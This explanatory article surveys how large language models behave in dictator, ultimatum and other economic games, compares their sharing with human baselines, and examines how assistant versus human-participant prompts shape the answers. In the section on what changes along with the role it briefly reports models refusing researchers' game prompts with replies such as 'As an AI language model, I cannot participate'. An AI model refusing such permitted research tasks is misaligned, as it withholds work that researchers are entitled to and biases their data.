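# Language models in economic games, as simulated human participants and as assistants

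## What are economic games, and how do people play them?

Economic games are short decision tasks that economists and psychologists use to study how people share, trust and cooperate. Players get some money and a few rules, make one or two choices, and usually keep the money they end up with. In recent years, researchers have given the same tasks to large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting how it continues. Some ask the model to answer as a human participant would, mostly to get a cheap substitute for human subjects. Others ask the AI assistant what it would choose itself, to learn how an AI system would behave if someone let it handle money. Interpreting either kind of result requires knowing the games, how people play them, and how a model produces an answer.

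### The rules, and what a selfish player would do

The dictator game is the simplest economic game. One player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give a second player, who has no say. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, gathered 108 sets of instructions from experiments in 12 countries. In one of them, roughly, the dictator takes as many bills as they like from an envelope of ten $1 bills, and an anonymous stranger gets the rest. A dictator who leaves $3 keeps $7. The giving rate, which is the share of the money a player hands over, is then 30%.

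A purely selfish dictator keeps all the money. Researchers like the game because the stranger can't retaliate, so the dictator has no strategic reason to give. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benevolent Dictators?* that anything the dictator gives must therefore come from another motive, such as generosity or a concern for fairness. The dictator may also not want to look greedy in front of the experimenter.

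In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, such as $2 out of $10. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $8 and the responder gets $2. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any offer above zero, and a selfish proposer who expected this would offer the smallest amount the rules allow. Real players behave differently. In *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders reject offers more often when the share is smaller. A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to stop the proposer from getting $8.

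Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game in 1995, giving two players $10 each. The sender passes any part of that to the receiver, the experimenter triples the amount passed, and the receiver decides how much to send back. If the sender passes $4, the receiver gets $12 and now holds $22. If the receiver then returns $6, the sender finishes with $12 and the receiver with $16, so both gain. But a selfish receiver returns nothing, and a selfish sender who expects this passes nothing, so both stay at $10.

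EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* gives the results of that first experiment. Of 32 senders, 30 sent something. The average was $5.16, and the amounts ranged from $1 to the full $10, which five people sent. Among the 28 receivers whose partner had sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent. Senders got back $4.56 on average, so they lost a little money overall by trusting a stranger.

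How much people send in the trust game depends a good deal on who runs the experiment and how. In *Cultures of Kindness*, Johnson and Mislin collected 84 replications of the game. Senders passed an average of 31% of their money in one replication and 76% in another. Johnson and Mislin attributed about 40% of the variation in sending to differences in procedure. Their larger analysis of 162 replications, *Trust games* (2011), found that the amount sent also depended on whether the other player was a real person or a simulated one.

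The public goods game extends the problem to a group. For example, four players might start with $10 each. Every player puts some amount into a common pot, the experimenter doubles the pot, and all four share it equally, regardless of what they put in. Each dollar contributed becomes two dollars, but the contributor gets back only 50 cents, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If everyone does that, each keeps $10, whereas if everyone puts in everything, each ends up with $20. Players are tempted to hold back because, if three contribute $10 and the fourth contributes nothing, the three end up with $15 each and the fourth with $25.

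Here a player's choice depends heavily on what they expect the others to do. Chaudhuri (2011), a survey of the laboratory evidence, describes many participants as "conditional cooperators", people who contribute more when they expect the rest of the group to contribute more. A player who contributes nothing might therefore be selfish, or might expect the others to contribute little. The dictator game avoids this problem because the recipient makes no choice for the dictator to predict.

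### How people play the dictator game

The standard human baseline comes from Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 616 dictator game experiments. On average, dictators gave away about 28% of the money.

Players differed widely around the average gift of 28%, though. About 36% of them gave nothing, about 17% gave exactly half, about 5% gave everything, and the remaining 42% or so gave some other amount. Among those who gave something, the average gift was above 40% (roughly 28 divided by 64). The overall average is about 12 points below the 40% that proposers offer in the ultimatum game. This gap seems to be the part of an ultimatum offer that comes from caution about the responder's veto, but the estimate is rough because the two figures pool different people and procedures.

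The spread of choices over the possible amounts matters as much as the average. Suppose there are three groups of 100 dictators, and each dictator has $10. In the first group, everyone gives $2.80. In the second, 28 people give everything and 72 give nothing. In the third, the gifts are spread like those in Engel's data. The average gift is $2.80 in all three groups, but living among them, raising money from them or writing rules for them would be very different.

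If a language model took the place of the first group and answered "$3" every time, it would come very close to the human average but miss the largest block of human players, who keep all the money. If it answered "$5" every time, it would match about one person in six. Researchers have several measures of how closely a set of model answers resembles a set of human ones, and a measure that compares only averages would give the "$3" model a good score even though its answers don't vary as people's do.

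The human figures also vary between collections of studies. In Capraro and colleagues' collection, the average gift over 94 versions of the standard game was 30.6%, close to Engel's. In the 41 studies with full distributions, 34.7% of dictators gave nothing, 25.9% gave half and 8.5% gave everything. As in Engel's data, the peaks are at zero, half and the whole sum, and Capraro and colleagues interpret them as three kinds of player: self-interested, averse to inequality, and fully altruistic. But the share of even splitters is nine points higher than Engel's. A model that split evenly in 22% of its answers would therefore look too generous compared with Engel's data and not generous enough compared with Capraro's.

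These figures vary with how anonymous the dictator is, how much money is at stake and whom the experimenters recruit. The "typical human" to whom researchers compare a model is therefore a composite of whichever experiments people happened to run.

Small changes to the description of the game can also affect how much people give. Capraro and colleagues discuss an all-or-nothing version that experimenters ran with six different verbs while keeping the money at stake the same. When the instructions offered the chance to "boost" the other player, 5% of dictators chose the generous option. When the instructions described the selfish option as "stealing", 29% chose the generous one. In eight other experiments, the dictator could also take money from the recipient, and on average dictators took more than they gave. Engel had found no significant effect of such an option. Zhang and Ortmann checked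 his analysis in 2014 and, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, a record of attempts to reproduce the study, found it robust in general but estimated that the option to take clearly reduced giving. So a jump in a language model's giving rate after a change of wording doesn't by itself distinguish the model from people.

It is also unclear how well giving in the laboratory predicts generosity elsewhere. Ma (2024) notes in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* that some studies find a modest correlation between choices in such experiments and real-life helping, while others find none.

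### How a chat model comes to give an answer

A language model receives these games as text, and its answer depends on how its developers trained it. Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through a neural network and repeatedly adjust the network to better predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. Given the first lines of the instructions for a dictator game, it may continue with more instructions, a participant's reply, or the results section of a paper, because all of these appear in texts that begin that way. Its training text comes from both selfish and generous writers, and Ma points out that a model trained on it picks up a wide range of human values, along with stereotypes and biases.

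The second stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of an AI answering users' questions well. They usually then have people compare alternative answers, and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Some developers also train the model to revise its own answers according to written principles. The result is a chat model with a default persona, a helpful and polite assistant, which it uses unless asked to play someone else. Post-training could plausibly affect the model's choices about money. Capraro and colleagues suspect that it may be one reason why GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, predicted that people would be more generous than they are, though they add that outsiders can't easily check this.

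Whoever builds an application on a chat model can also give it a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation and that the user often never sees. It can be a single line, such as "You are a helpful assistant.", or several pages long. Einwiller and colleagues compared eight system prompts in their dictator games, of which one was empty, three were very short, and four were long ones that companies had written for their own chatbots. An experimenter can use the system prompt to cast the model as a human participant or to leave it as the assistant. The rules of the game then usually follow in the user's message.

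Even with all of this text held fixed, the same model can give different answers. At each step the network assigns a score to every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls the conversion. With scores z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the possible tokens. At T = 1 the probabilities are the ones the model learned. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest token more strongly, until near zero the software picks it practically every time, and higher temperatures flatten the differences.

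Suppose that when the model must name an amount, it gives "5" a probability of 70%, "3" a probability of 20% and "0" a probability of 10% (invented numbers). At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 91%, 7% and 2%, and at a temperature of 2 they become about 52%, 28% and 20%. Only the temperature, which the experimenter sets, differs between the two cases. When a model writes out its reasoning before it names an amount, it samples every token, so a chance difference in early wording can lead to a different amount.

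Researchers therefore can't learn much from a single answer, so they ask many times, starting a new conversation each time so that the model has no record of its earlier answers. Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral wordings of the same request and ran each one ten times at a temperature of 1. This gave them up to 100 answers for each model and setting, with fewer when a model refused to play or replied without a usable number. Using ten wordings guards against one phrase skewing the result. The researchers can then calculate the average giving rate and the spread of the answers, as Engel did for people.

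The two spreads have different origins, however. A hundred dictators in a laboratory are separate people with their own histories, each choosing once, while a hundred answers from one model differ because of the random draw, the wording and whatever the prompt adds about who is choosing. If a model puts 98% of its probability on an even split, asking it 10,000 times instead of 100 will measure that 98% more precisely, but it won't reproduce the third of people who keep everything. A higher temperature would widen the spread, but the added variety would come from the experimenter's choice of setting.

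## What changes when the prompt says "human participant" instead of "assistant"?

The opening words of a prompt determine whose choice the model's answer represents. For example, a researcher who wants a model to play a dictator game with $100 can keep the rules the same and vary the opening in five ways.

| Kind of prompt | Example of an opening | Who is choosing | Whose $100 it is |
|---|---|---|---|
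| Assistant prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." | The AI assistant | The assistant's, though it can't spend it |
| Unnamed-role prompt | "You are a decision maker." | Unclear | It belongs to "you", whoever that is |
| Human-participant prompt | "Act as a human decision maker." | An imagined person | The imagined person's |
| Human with a described background | "You are a retired nurse of 68 who lives in Leeds." | An imagined person of that kind | That person's |
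| Prediction prompt | "A participant received $100 to divide. How much did they give away?" | Someone else, whose choice the model estimates | The participant's |

The model receives no real money in any of these versions, but the same answer, say $50, means something different in each.

### What the answers are evidence of

An assistant prompt addresses the model as an AI assistant and asks what it would choose. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used one for a $100 dictator game with four models. The system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." The first user message was "Hi, let's play a game", and the next gave the rules and an example in which the player keeps $60 and gives $40. The answer is evidence of how the assistant character responds to such a request, and perhaps of how an AI system would treat money of its own. But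 the assistant has no expenses, so it loses nothing by giving away $50, whereas a human dictator in a laboratory goes home with $50 less.

A human-participant prompt tells the model to be, or answer as, a person taking part in an experiment. Wang and colleagues, for example, began the system prompt with "I want you to act as a human decision maker." In one task, the model had to divide 100 points between itself and an anonymous stranger 25 times. The answers are evidence of how the model portrays people, and researchers can compare them with what people do. Giving 50 points every time is a poor portrayal of people under this prompt, but it isn't a mistake under an assistant prompt, because the assistant isn't standing in for anyone.

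The prompt can also describe the person. According to Wang and colleagues, Brookins and DeBacker told a model that it was an undergraduate so that they could compare its choices with those of undergraduates. For *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) collected web pages about six small societies, such as the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, and had a language model condense the pages into a profile of each society. Their prompt began "You are a member of a tribe with the following characteristics", followed by the profile.

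Answers to a prompt like this are evidence of how the model represents such people, and that representation comes largely from outsiders. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that mostly Western writers produced the text behind their profiles, with Wikipedia and National Geographic among the common sources. They knew of dictator game experiments with only three of the six societies, so they could not check the model's answers against real choices for the other three. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem with short descriptions. A model told to answer as a member of a group tends to answer like an outsider describing that group, probably because writers rarely mention their own demographic details.

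In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) describe a motive instead of a background, with lines such as "You only care about fairness between players". If a model keeps all the money after reading that it cares only about its own payoff, it has followed the instruction. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show how common selfish people are.

With a prediction prompt, the researcher asks the model what other people would choose, so the model makes no choice itself. The answer is evidence of what the model has learned about people. GPT-4's overly generous estimates in Capraro and colleagues' study were predictions of this kind. A single prediction can describe a whole group, such as an estimate that 35 of 100 dictators will keep everything, while a single answer to a human-participant prompt gives one imagined person's choice. A model could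 therefore predict the group's choices correctly and still choose $50 every time it plays a member of that group.

### Who is "you"?

An unnamed-role prompt addresses the chooser as "you" and gives the rules without specifying whether the chooser is a person or an AI. For example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used the system prompt "You are a decision maker. You are paired with another player." They then asked the model how to divide $100.

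Instructions like these were written for laboratory experiments, where "you" means the person reading them. When a researcher gives them to a chat model, "you" could mean the AI assistant, which is the model's default persona. It could also mean a human participant, because such instructions in the model's training data are nearly always addressed to people, and because only people can keep the money.

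Small differences in wording may lead a model to answer as a human participant or as an assistant. Zhang and colleagues began their public goods game with "You are a participant in a game with 3 other players", which sounds more like a laboratory experiment than "decision maker" does. Horton and colleagues took their dictator games from an experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, who called the two players Person A and Person B. A prompt that keeps those labels already suggests that the dictator is human. The amount the model names doesn't show which role it took, because $50 is a plausible answer in both.

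Researchers nevertheless often report such answers as the model's own preference, a habit that comes from experiments in which economists infer people's preferences from their choices. Zhang and colleagues call their prompt neutral because it assigns no persona, and they treat the average gift as a measure of the model's altruism. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, gave away 46.4% of the money on average. As in the human game, this interpretation assumes that the chooser would rather have the money, which is a safe assumption about a person whom the experimenter will pay but much less safe about a model.

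Horton and colleagues interpret similar answers differently. They gave models the rules with no persona, and the answers did not resemble human choices. They say they want to use models to understand people, not to study the models for their own sake, so they treat a mismatch as a flaw in the simulation.

Wang and colleagues present their dictator game results as the models' "economic preferences", but also recommend treating a model without a persona as a counterpart to a representative person. They describe their standard prompts as having no specific persona, although one set uses "human decision maker" and the other "helpful assistant".

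When a prompt says "you" without naming a role, "you" plausibly means the assistant, since that is the default. If so, a model should give about the same amount under that prompt as under an assistant prompt, and a different amount under a human-participant prompt. A researcher would need to run all three prompts to check this.

Some prompts mix the roles of assistant and human participant. When González Bonorino and colleagues ran the dictator game without a tribal profile, the prompt was "You are an assistant that has been selected to participate in an economic experiment." Experimenters normally select people, so this sentence puts an AI in a human's position. The researchers used ChatGPT's answers to this prompt as a benchmark for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and noted that ChatGPT was more generous than such people usually are. It may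 have simulated those people badly, or it may have answered as an assistant, in which case there is no reason to expect it to behave like them.

Wang and colleagues created similar mixtures by varying the persona in their games, with system prompts such as "You are a helpful male assistant" and "You are a helpful young child assistant". A child and an AI assistant might treat $100 quite differently, so the model has to act like one of them or blend the two.

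### Choosing with a user's money

In practice, an AI assistant that divides money will usually be dividing someone else's, as when a user asks it to settle a shared bill or agree on a refund. A dictator game that matches this situation would open with something like "You are an assistant acting for a user, who has $100 to divide with another person." The assistant still makes the choice, but a gift of $50 now costs the user $50. An assistant that splits its own imaginary money evenly might be generous or might have no use for money, and neither reason would justify giving away half of the user's money. Answers to an ordinary assistant prompt are therefore weak evidence of how the model would act on someone's behalf.

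Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied what people think a model should do in that position. They asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate each of the 11 ways of splitting £10 in whole pounds, from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. Half rated splits made by a person, and the other half rated splits made by a language model that the person had delegated the decision to. Participants earned an extra 50p if their rating of a randomly chosen split matched the most common rating in their group. The ratings therefore reflect what people believe others approve of, which may differ from their own opinions.

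Both groups rated the equal split as the most appropriate, but participants rated every gift from nothing to £7 as less appropriate when a language model chose it than when a person did. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap was about 0.2 for gifts of £4 and £5. Because even an equal split got a lower rating when a model chose it, people seem to object partly to delegating the decision. The gap was also wider for splits that favoured the dictator than for those that favoured the recipient, so people may also suspect the model's owner of using it to get a better deal.

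In a second experiment, Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,505 people in the US how appropriate it was to reject various offers in an ultimatum game. Participants found it about as appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on a person's behalf as for the person to do so. People seem more comfortable with a model that turns down offers for its user than with one that decides how much a stranger gets. But the participants in both experiments were onlookers, and users dividing their own £10 may well want the model to keep more of it.

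### What else changes along with the role

Wang and colleagues published answers from a "human decision maker" and from a "helpful assistant", but the difference between them can't be credited to the role alone because the tasks and instructions also differed. The human decision maker made 25 choices in a row, with points that converted into dollars at changing rates, and was told to pick the solutions "that you like most". The assistant divided $100 once, after a friendly greeting, and had no such instructions. Wang and colleagues used the two prompts for separate questions and didn't compare the answers.

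To isolate the effect of the role, a researcher has to compare prompts that differ only in the role. Zhang and colleagues did this for personality with two prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish". They also wrote eight variations with other sums, synonyms and phrasings so that their findings wouldn't depend on a single wording. The equivalent test for role would compare "You are a human decision maker" with "You are an AI decision maker". Most published prompts differ by much more than a word, and several of the usual differences can be mistaken for an effect of the role.

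One of these differences is who the other player is. In the prompts of González Bonorino and colleagues, the recipient is another "tribe member" if the model has a tribal profile and another "player" if it doesn't. People may well give more to a member of their own group than to an anonymous player, so some of the difference between the two prompts could come from the recipient. "Player" could also mean another AI system in an assistant prompt, while in a human-participant prompt it almost certainly means a person. People send different amounts in the trust game depending on whether their partner is real, so this could matter for models too. Researchers can avoid the problem by stating who the recipient is, in the same words for every role.

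The answer format can matter as much as the persona. Wang and colleagues replaced a free choice of amount with a menu of 21 options and compared the averages for four models, each making five kinds of decision. The menu produced a statistically significant change in 11 of the 20 cases (55%), compared with 36% of cases for personas such as "male" or "mathematician". These figures count detectable changes and don't measure their size.

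González Bonorino and colleagues used a format further from the usual game, in which an experimenter proposes 11 splits and the model answers yes or no to each one separately. A model can accept several splits, so its answers don't specify a single gift, and comparing them with an ordinary giving rate requires further assumptions.

The stake often changes as well. González Bonorino and colleagues told the model that its $10 represented a day's work, while Wang and colleagues offered $100 and didn't say what it was worth to the player. The same sum isn't the same stake in every role, because money that matters a great deal to a subsistence farmer is of no use to an assistant. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether larger stakes change how much a model gives in the dictator game. They raised the stakes only in the 25-choice tasks, which measured how consistent a model's choices were with one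 another. When they multiplied the stakes by 1,000 in a task about risk, the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, fell from 0.980 to 0.802, where 1 is perfect consistency.

Refusals depend more directly on the role, because a model can't stay in the role of a human participant and refuse on the grounds that it is an AI. Wang and colleagues quote two refusals from earlier studies that both begin "As an AI language model". One continues "I cannot participate in surveys nor accept tokens as payment", and the other "I am not capable of making decisions on my own." Researchers commonly discard such answers and keep asking until they have enough valid ones.

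Suppose a model refuses to play 40 times out of 100 as the assistant and never as a human participant (invented numbers). After the researcher replaces the refusals with valid answers, each role has 100 amounts, but the assistant's average describes only the conversations in which it agreed to play. If the wordings that provoke refusals would also have produced unusually large gifts, discarding the refusals makes the assistant look less generous than it would have been. Only four of the 12 published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported what share of answers were invalid.

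## How does a model split money when asked as the assistant?

When asked as an assistant to share a sum of money, most chat models split it evenly, and the others usually give away more than half. The best evidence is one study of eight models, the newest about a year and a half old. Economists published three more studies in 2026 that report many more numbers, but their prompts rarely address the model as an assistant. One doesn't name a role, one implies in some prompts that the chooser is an AI, and one tells the model to answer as a human.

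### Eight models under eight system prompts

Einwiller and colleagues used "You are a helpful assistant." as their default system prompt, so their dictator game addresses the model as an assistant in the strict sense. The user message gave the model $10 to divide between itself and "a participant". The eight models were Mixtral (Mistral, December 2023), Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic, March 2024), Llama 3 70B (Meta, April 2024), Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba, September 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google, February 2025), V3 (DeepSeek, March 2025 version), Grok 3 mini (xAI, April 2025) and GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI, April 2025).

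Most of the models typically split the money evenly, whatever the system prompt, sum or unit, whereas people keep more than two thirds on average. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Qwen, by contrast, kept the larger share more often than the other models.

Replacing one short system prompt with another made little difference, except to Mixtral. The long prompts that companies had written for their own chatbots had more effect. DeepSeek's prompt made the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama models more generous, and Grok's did the same to Gemini, GPT and Llama, but Claude's changed little. Every model ran under every prompt, so Gemini, for example, sometimes answered under instructions a competitor had written for a different product. The long prompts differ from one another in many ways, so the experiment can't show which lines made the models more generous.

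The size of these shifts is hard to estimate because Einwiller and colleagues published plots without averages. Their text is also inconsistent about whether Llama and DeepSeek shifted under the long prompts. Gemini was the least steady model. It gave away a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people give a smaller share, and it gave far more when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin".

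### A formula for disliking unequal splits

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a well-known explanation for sharing in 1999. In their account, players want money but also dislike unequal outcomes. If a player ends up with x and the other player with y, the value of the outcome to the first player is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The weight α applies when the player has less than the other player, and β applies when the player has more. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) describes α as envy and β as guilt.

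Suppose a dictator with a guilt weight of 0.6 divides $10. Keeping $8 and giving $2 leaves a gap of $6, so that split is worth 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4, and an even split is worth 5, so this dictator splits evenly. With a guilt weight of 0.4, keeping $8 is worth 5.6, keeping everything is worth 6, and an even split is still worth 5, so the dictator keeps everything. The choice changes at a weight of 0.5, because giving away a dollar costs the dictator a dollar and narrows the gap by two.

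Past the halfway point, each extra dollar given away still costs a dollar and now widens a gap in the other player's favor. A player would therefore never give more than half, with or without envy. The formula also allows a gift of $3 only if the weight on guilt is exactly 0.5, where the player is indifferent. Researchers who fit the formula to real choices add a random term, so that the best option is only the most likely one.

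In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that anyone can download and fitted the formula to nine of them. In their version of the dictator game, the recipient could reject the offer, but the dictator then kept the whole pot.

None of Cook and colleagues' basic prompts names an assistant. In one, the user says that a pot "must be divided between us" and asks what share the model will offer "to me". The recipient is therefore the user. Developers train chat models to please users, and Cook and colleagues warn that this training may favour agreeable answers over selfish ones. A second prompt describes a game between Player A and Player B and adds "You are Player A." A third asks the model to help Player A and adds that Player A wants as many points as possible.

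The table gives the two fitted weights and the approximate share offered under each prompt. The shares follow from the regression estimates of Cook and colleagues.

| Model | Released | Offer to the user | Offer as Player A | Offer when advising Player A | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | May 2024 | 49% | 49% | 44% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| OLMo 2 | Nov 2024 | 51% | 54% | 53% | 3.7 | 1.1 |
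| Phi 4 | Dec 2024 | 54% | 45% | 52% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 | Mar 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Mar 2025 | 16% | 44% | 1% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Apr 2025 | 46% | 45% | 1% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 20% | 2% | 2% | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | Apr 2025 | 36% | 44% | 30% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | Apr 2025 | 34% | 47% | 35% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
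| Mistral Small 3.2 | June 2025 | 29% | 51% | 6% | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Eight of the ten models offered between 44% and 54% of the pot as Player A. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, so its offers had no variation to fit. The size of the pot made almost no difference for any model. Both Mistral Small models and Llama 4 Scout advised Player A to offer almost nothing, but the reminder about points appears only in the advice prompt, so the drop can't be attributed to advising alone.

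For people, Cook and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi, which gives weights of about 0.42 and 0.49. Cook and colleagues publish logarithms, and the table shows the converted values. They also swap Fehr and Schmidt's letters. It is unclear whether they swapped the human figures too, but the two are so close that it hardly matters. Apart from Maverick, every model they could fit has a guilt weight at least three times the human one, and they conclude that models are more averse to inequality than people are.

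That conclusion may be too strong. A player with a guilt weight above 1 would destroy some of its own money to reduce its lead over the other player. At Phi 4's weight of 1.5, keeping $8 and giving $2 is worth 8 − 1.5 × 6 = −1, which is worse than both players getting nothing, worth 0. Fehr and Schmidt excluded such weights as implausible.

Some models' explanations also suggest that they misread the game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that offers of "around 40-50% are commonly accepted", and Gemma 3 wrote that it was betting the user would "accept something rather than nothing". Both arguments apply to the ultimatum game, where the proposer gets nothing if the offer is rejected. In this game the proposer loses nothing, so some of the generosity may have been meant to avoid a loss that couldn't happen.

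A second estimate shows how much the results depend on the set-up. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used the ultimatum game to estimate a guilt weight of about 0.54 and an envy weight of 0.45 for Gemma, a family of Google models that dates from 2024. In people, the envy weight is usually larger. A guilt weight of 0.54 is just enough to produce an even split, yet Gemma 3 gave nothing in the game that Cook and colleagues ran.

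Cook and colleagues then disguised the game, which they call prompt masking. In one version, a currency trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount. If the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full market price, so the best discount for the trader is zero, as is the dictator's best offer. Both Llama 4 models answered zero. In a version where a landlord may lower a tenant's rent, Phi 4's answer fell from about half to between 6% and 16%, depending on the wording. But when the user asked what discount to give a friend or an acquaintance who wanted to buy leftover yen, Phi 4 still recommended about half.

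Cook and colleagues interpret the shift as weaker concern for others, and suggest that the disguise works partly by steering models away from what they know about published experiments. But the disguise also changes what an ordinary person would consider fair. Few people would think a trader ungenerous for charging a bank the market price. Cook and colleagues had no human answers to the disguised versions for comparison. Still, the result shows that a model's even split depends on whether it treats the situation as one in which people share.

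### Offers above half

Fehr and Schmidt's formula rules out giving more than half, but some models do it regularly. Araujo and Uhlig (*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, University of Chicago working paper, 2026) had six models play the ultimatum game with $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, and collected 50 answers for each combination of sum and players. The system prompt specified only the answer format. In one user prompt, the model divided money between itself and "another artificial intelligence model", which implies that the chooser is an AI. In another, it divided the money between itself and "a person", with no mention of its own role. In the other two, a user asked for advice on what to offer a person or an AI.

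Averaged over all four prompts, GPT-5 mini offered 7.5%, Gemma 3 23%, a DeepSeek-R1 model 33%, Llama 3.3 44%, Mistral 7B 62% and Llama 3.2 68%. Offers differed widely between prompts. The table shows roughly what each model offered when it played for itself, based on Araujo and Uhlig's best-fitting regression. The regression fits GPT-5 mini and Mistral 7B loosely, and for Llama 3.3 it gives two values above 100%, which the table caps at 100%.

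| Model | Released | To an AI, $10 | To an AI, $10,000 | To a person, $10 | To a person, $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | Dec 2023 | 57% | 48% | 78% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Sept 2024 | 68% | 32% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2024 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | Jan 2025 | 54% | 6% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Mar 2025 | 50% | 5% | 11% | 29% |
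| GPT-5 mini | Aug 2025 | 9% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Across all sums and both kinds of prompt, four of the six models offered more to a person than to an AI. The difference was 27 points for the DeepSeek model, 13 for Llama 3.2 and 7 each for GPT-5 mini and Mistral 7B. Gemma 3 offered 24 points more to an AI, and Llama 3.3 showed no reliable difference. The DeepSeek model's gap appeared only with larger sums. It offered both kinds of responder about half of $10, but at $10,000 it offered a person half and an AI 6%.

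Araujo and Uhlig call the offers above half an "altruistic mode", but the reasons the models gave were mostly about avoiding rejection. Mistral 7B, for example, advised a user to keep $1 and give $9 to the AI responder so that it would accept. That is a poor way to avoid rejection, since an even split would almost certainly be accepted. Llama 3.3 offered other AI systems nearly the whole pot, yet when Araujo and Uhlig asked it for the lowest share a responder should accept, its answers averaged 10%.

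Low offers can also reduce a model's earnings. Araujo and Uhlig assumed that people reject any offer under 25%. Under that assumption, GPT-5 mini, which offered people less than 20%, earned about 60% less from them than it could have.

### Ten models and stakes of up to 200,000 rupees

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested the widest range of well-known models, but all their prompts begin by telling the model to respond "as if you are human". The results therefore show how these models behave when given a human role, a sum in a real currency and a strong hint to be selfish, but they are not evidence of what an assistant would choose.

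The study copies an ultimatum game from a 2011 paper by Steffen Andersen and colleagues, who ran it in villages in north-east India. Stakes ranged from 20 rupees to 20,000, which was about 1,600 hours of local wages. To draw out low offers, Andersen and colleagues told proposers in the instructions that the lowest possible offer would let them leave with the most money. The average offer was 19% of the stake, less than half the usual figure for the game. It fell from 24% at the smallest stake to 12% at the largest.

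Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and a dictator game with similar instructions. They asked each model 150 times in every condition. The table shows the difference between each model's highest and lowest averages across the five stakes.

| Model | Version dated | Dictator gifts | Ultimatum offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 48–50% | 17–32% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Jan 2024 | 6–21% | 9–39% |
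| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 1–14% | 0–6% |
| GPT-4o | Nov 2024 | 43–48% | 28–37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | about 0% | 2–6% |
| Kimi K1.5 | Jan 2025 | 25–47% | 0–19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 13–34% | 34–45% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 13–47% | 42–50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept 2025 | 20–50% | 30–40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5 | Aug or Nov 2025 | 0–10% | 8–37% |

It is unclear which Opus model was tested, because the paper calls it Opus 4.1 in the text but lists the identifier of Opus 4.5. The paper also calls another model GPT-5.1 but lists the identifier of GPT-5. According to *Think Fast* (2026), the two Opus versions came out three months apart.

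A proposer who worries about rejection should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game, and people generally do. Half of the models offered less in the ultimatum game on average. GPT-4 gave away nearly half in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, but offered a quarter or less at most of the stakes in the ultimatum game, where a rejection would leave it with nothing. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its ultimatum offers steadily as the stakes rose, and it started far below the villagers. In the dictator game, Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all 300 times at four of the five stakes, but the share it gave changed with the stake, from half of 20 rupees to a fifth of 2,000 and back to half of 200,000.

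In a second version of the ultimatum prompt, Polachek and colleagues repeated the instruction to respond as a human just before the request for an answer. Offers rose by 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Opus and 15 for GPT-4, and fell by 7 for Sonnet 4.5. Both versions start with the instruction, so the comparison measures the effect of repeating it and can't show how the models would have answered as assistants.

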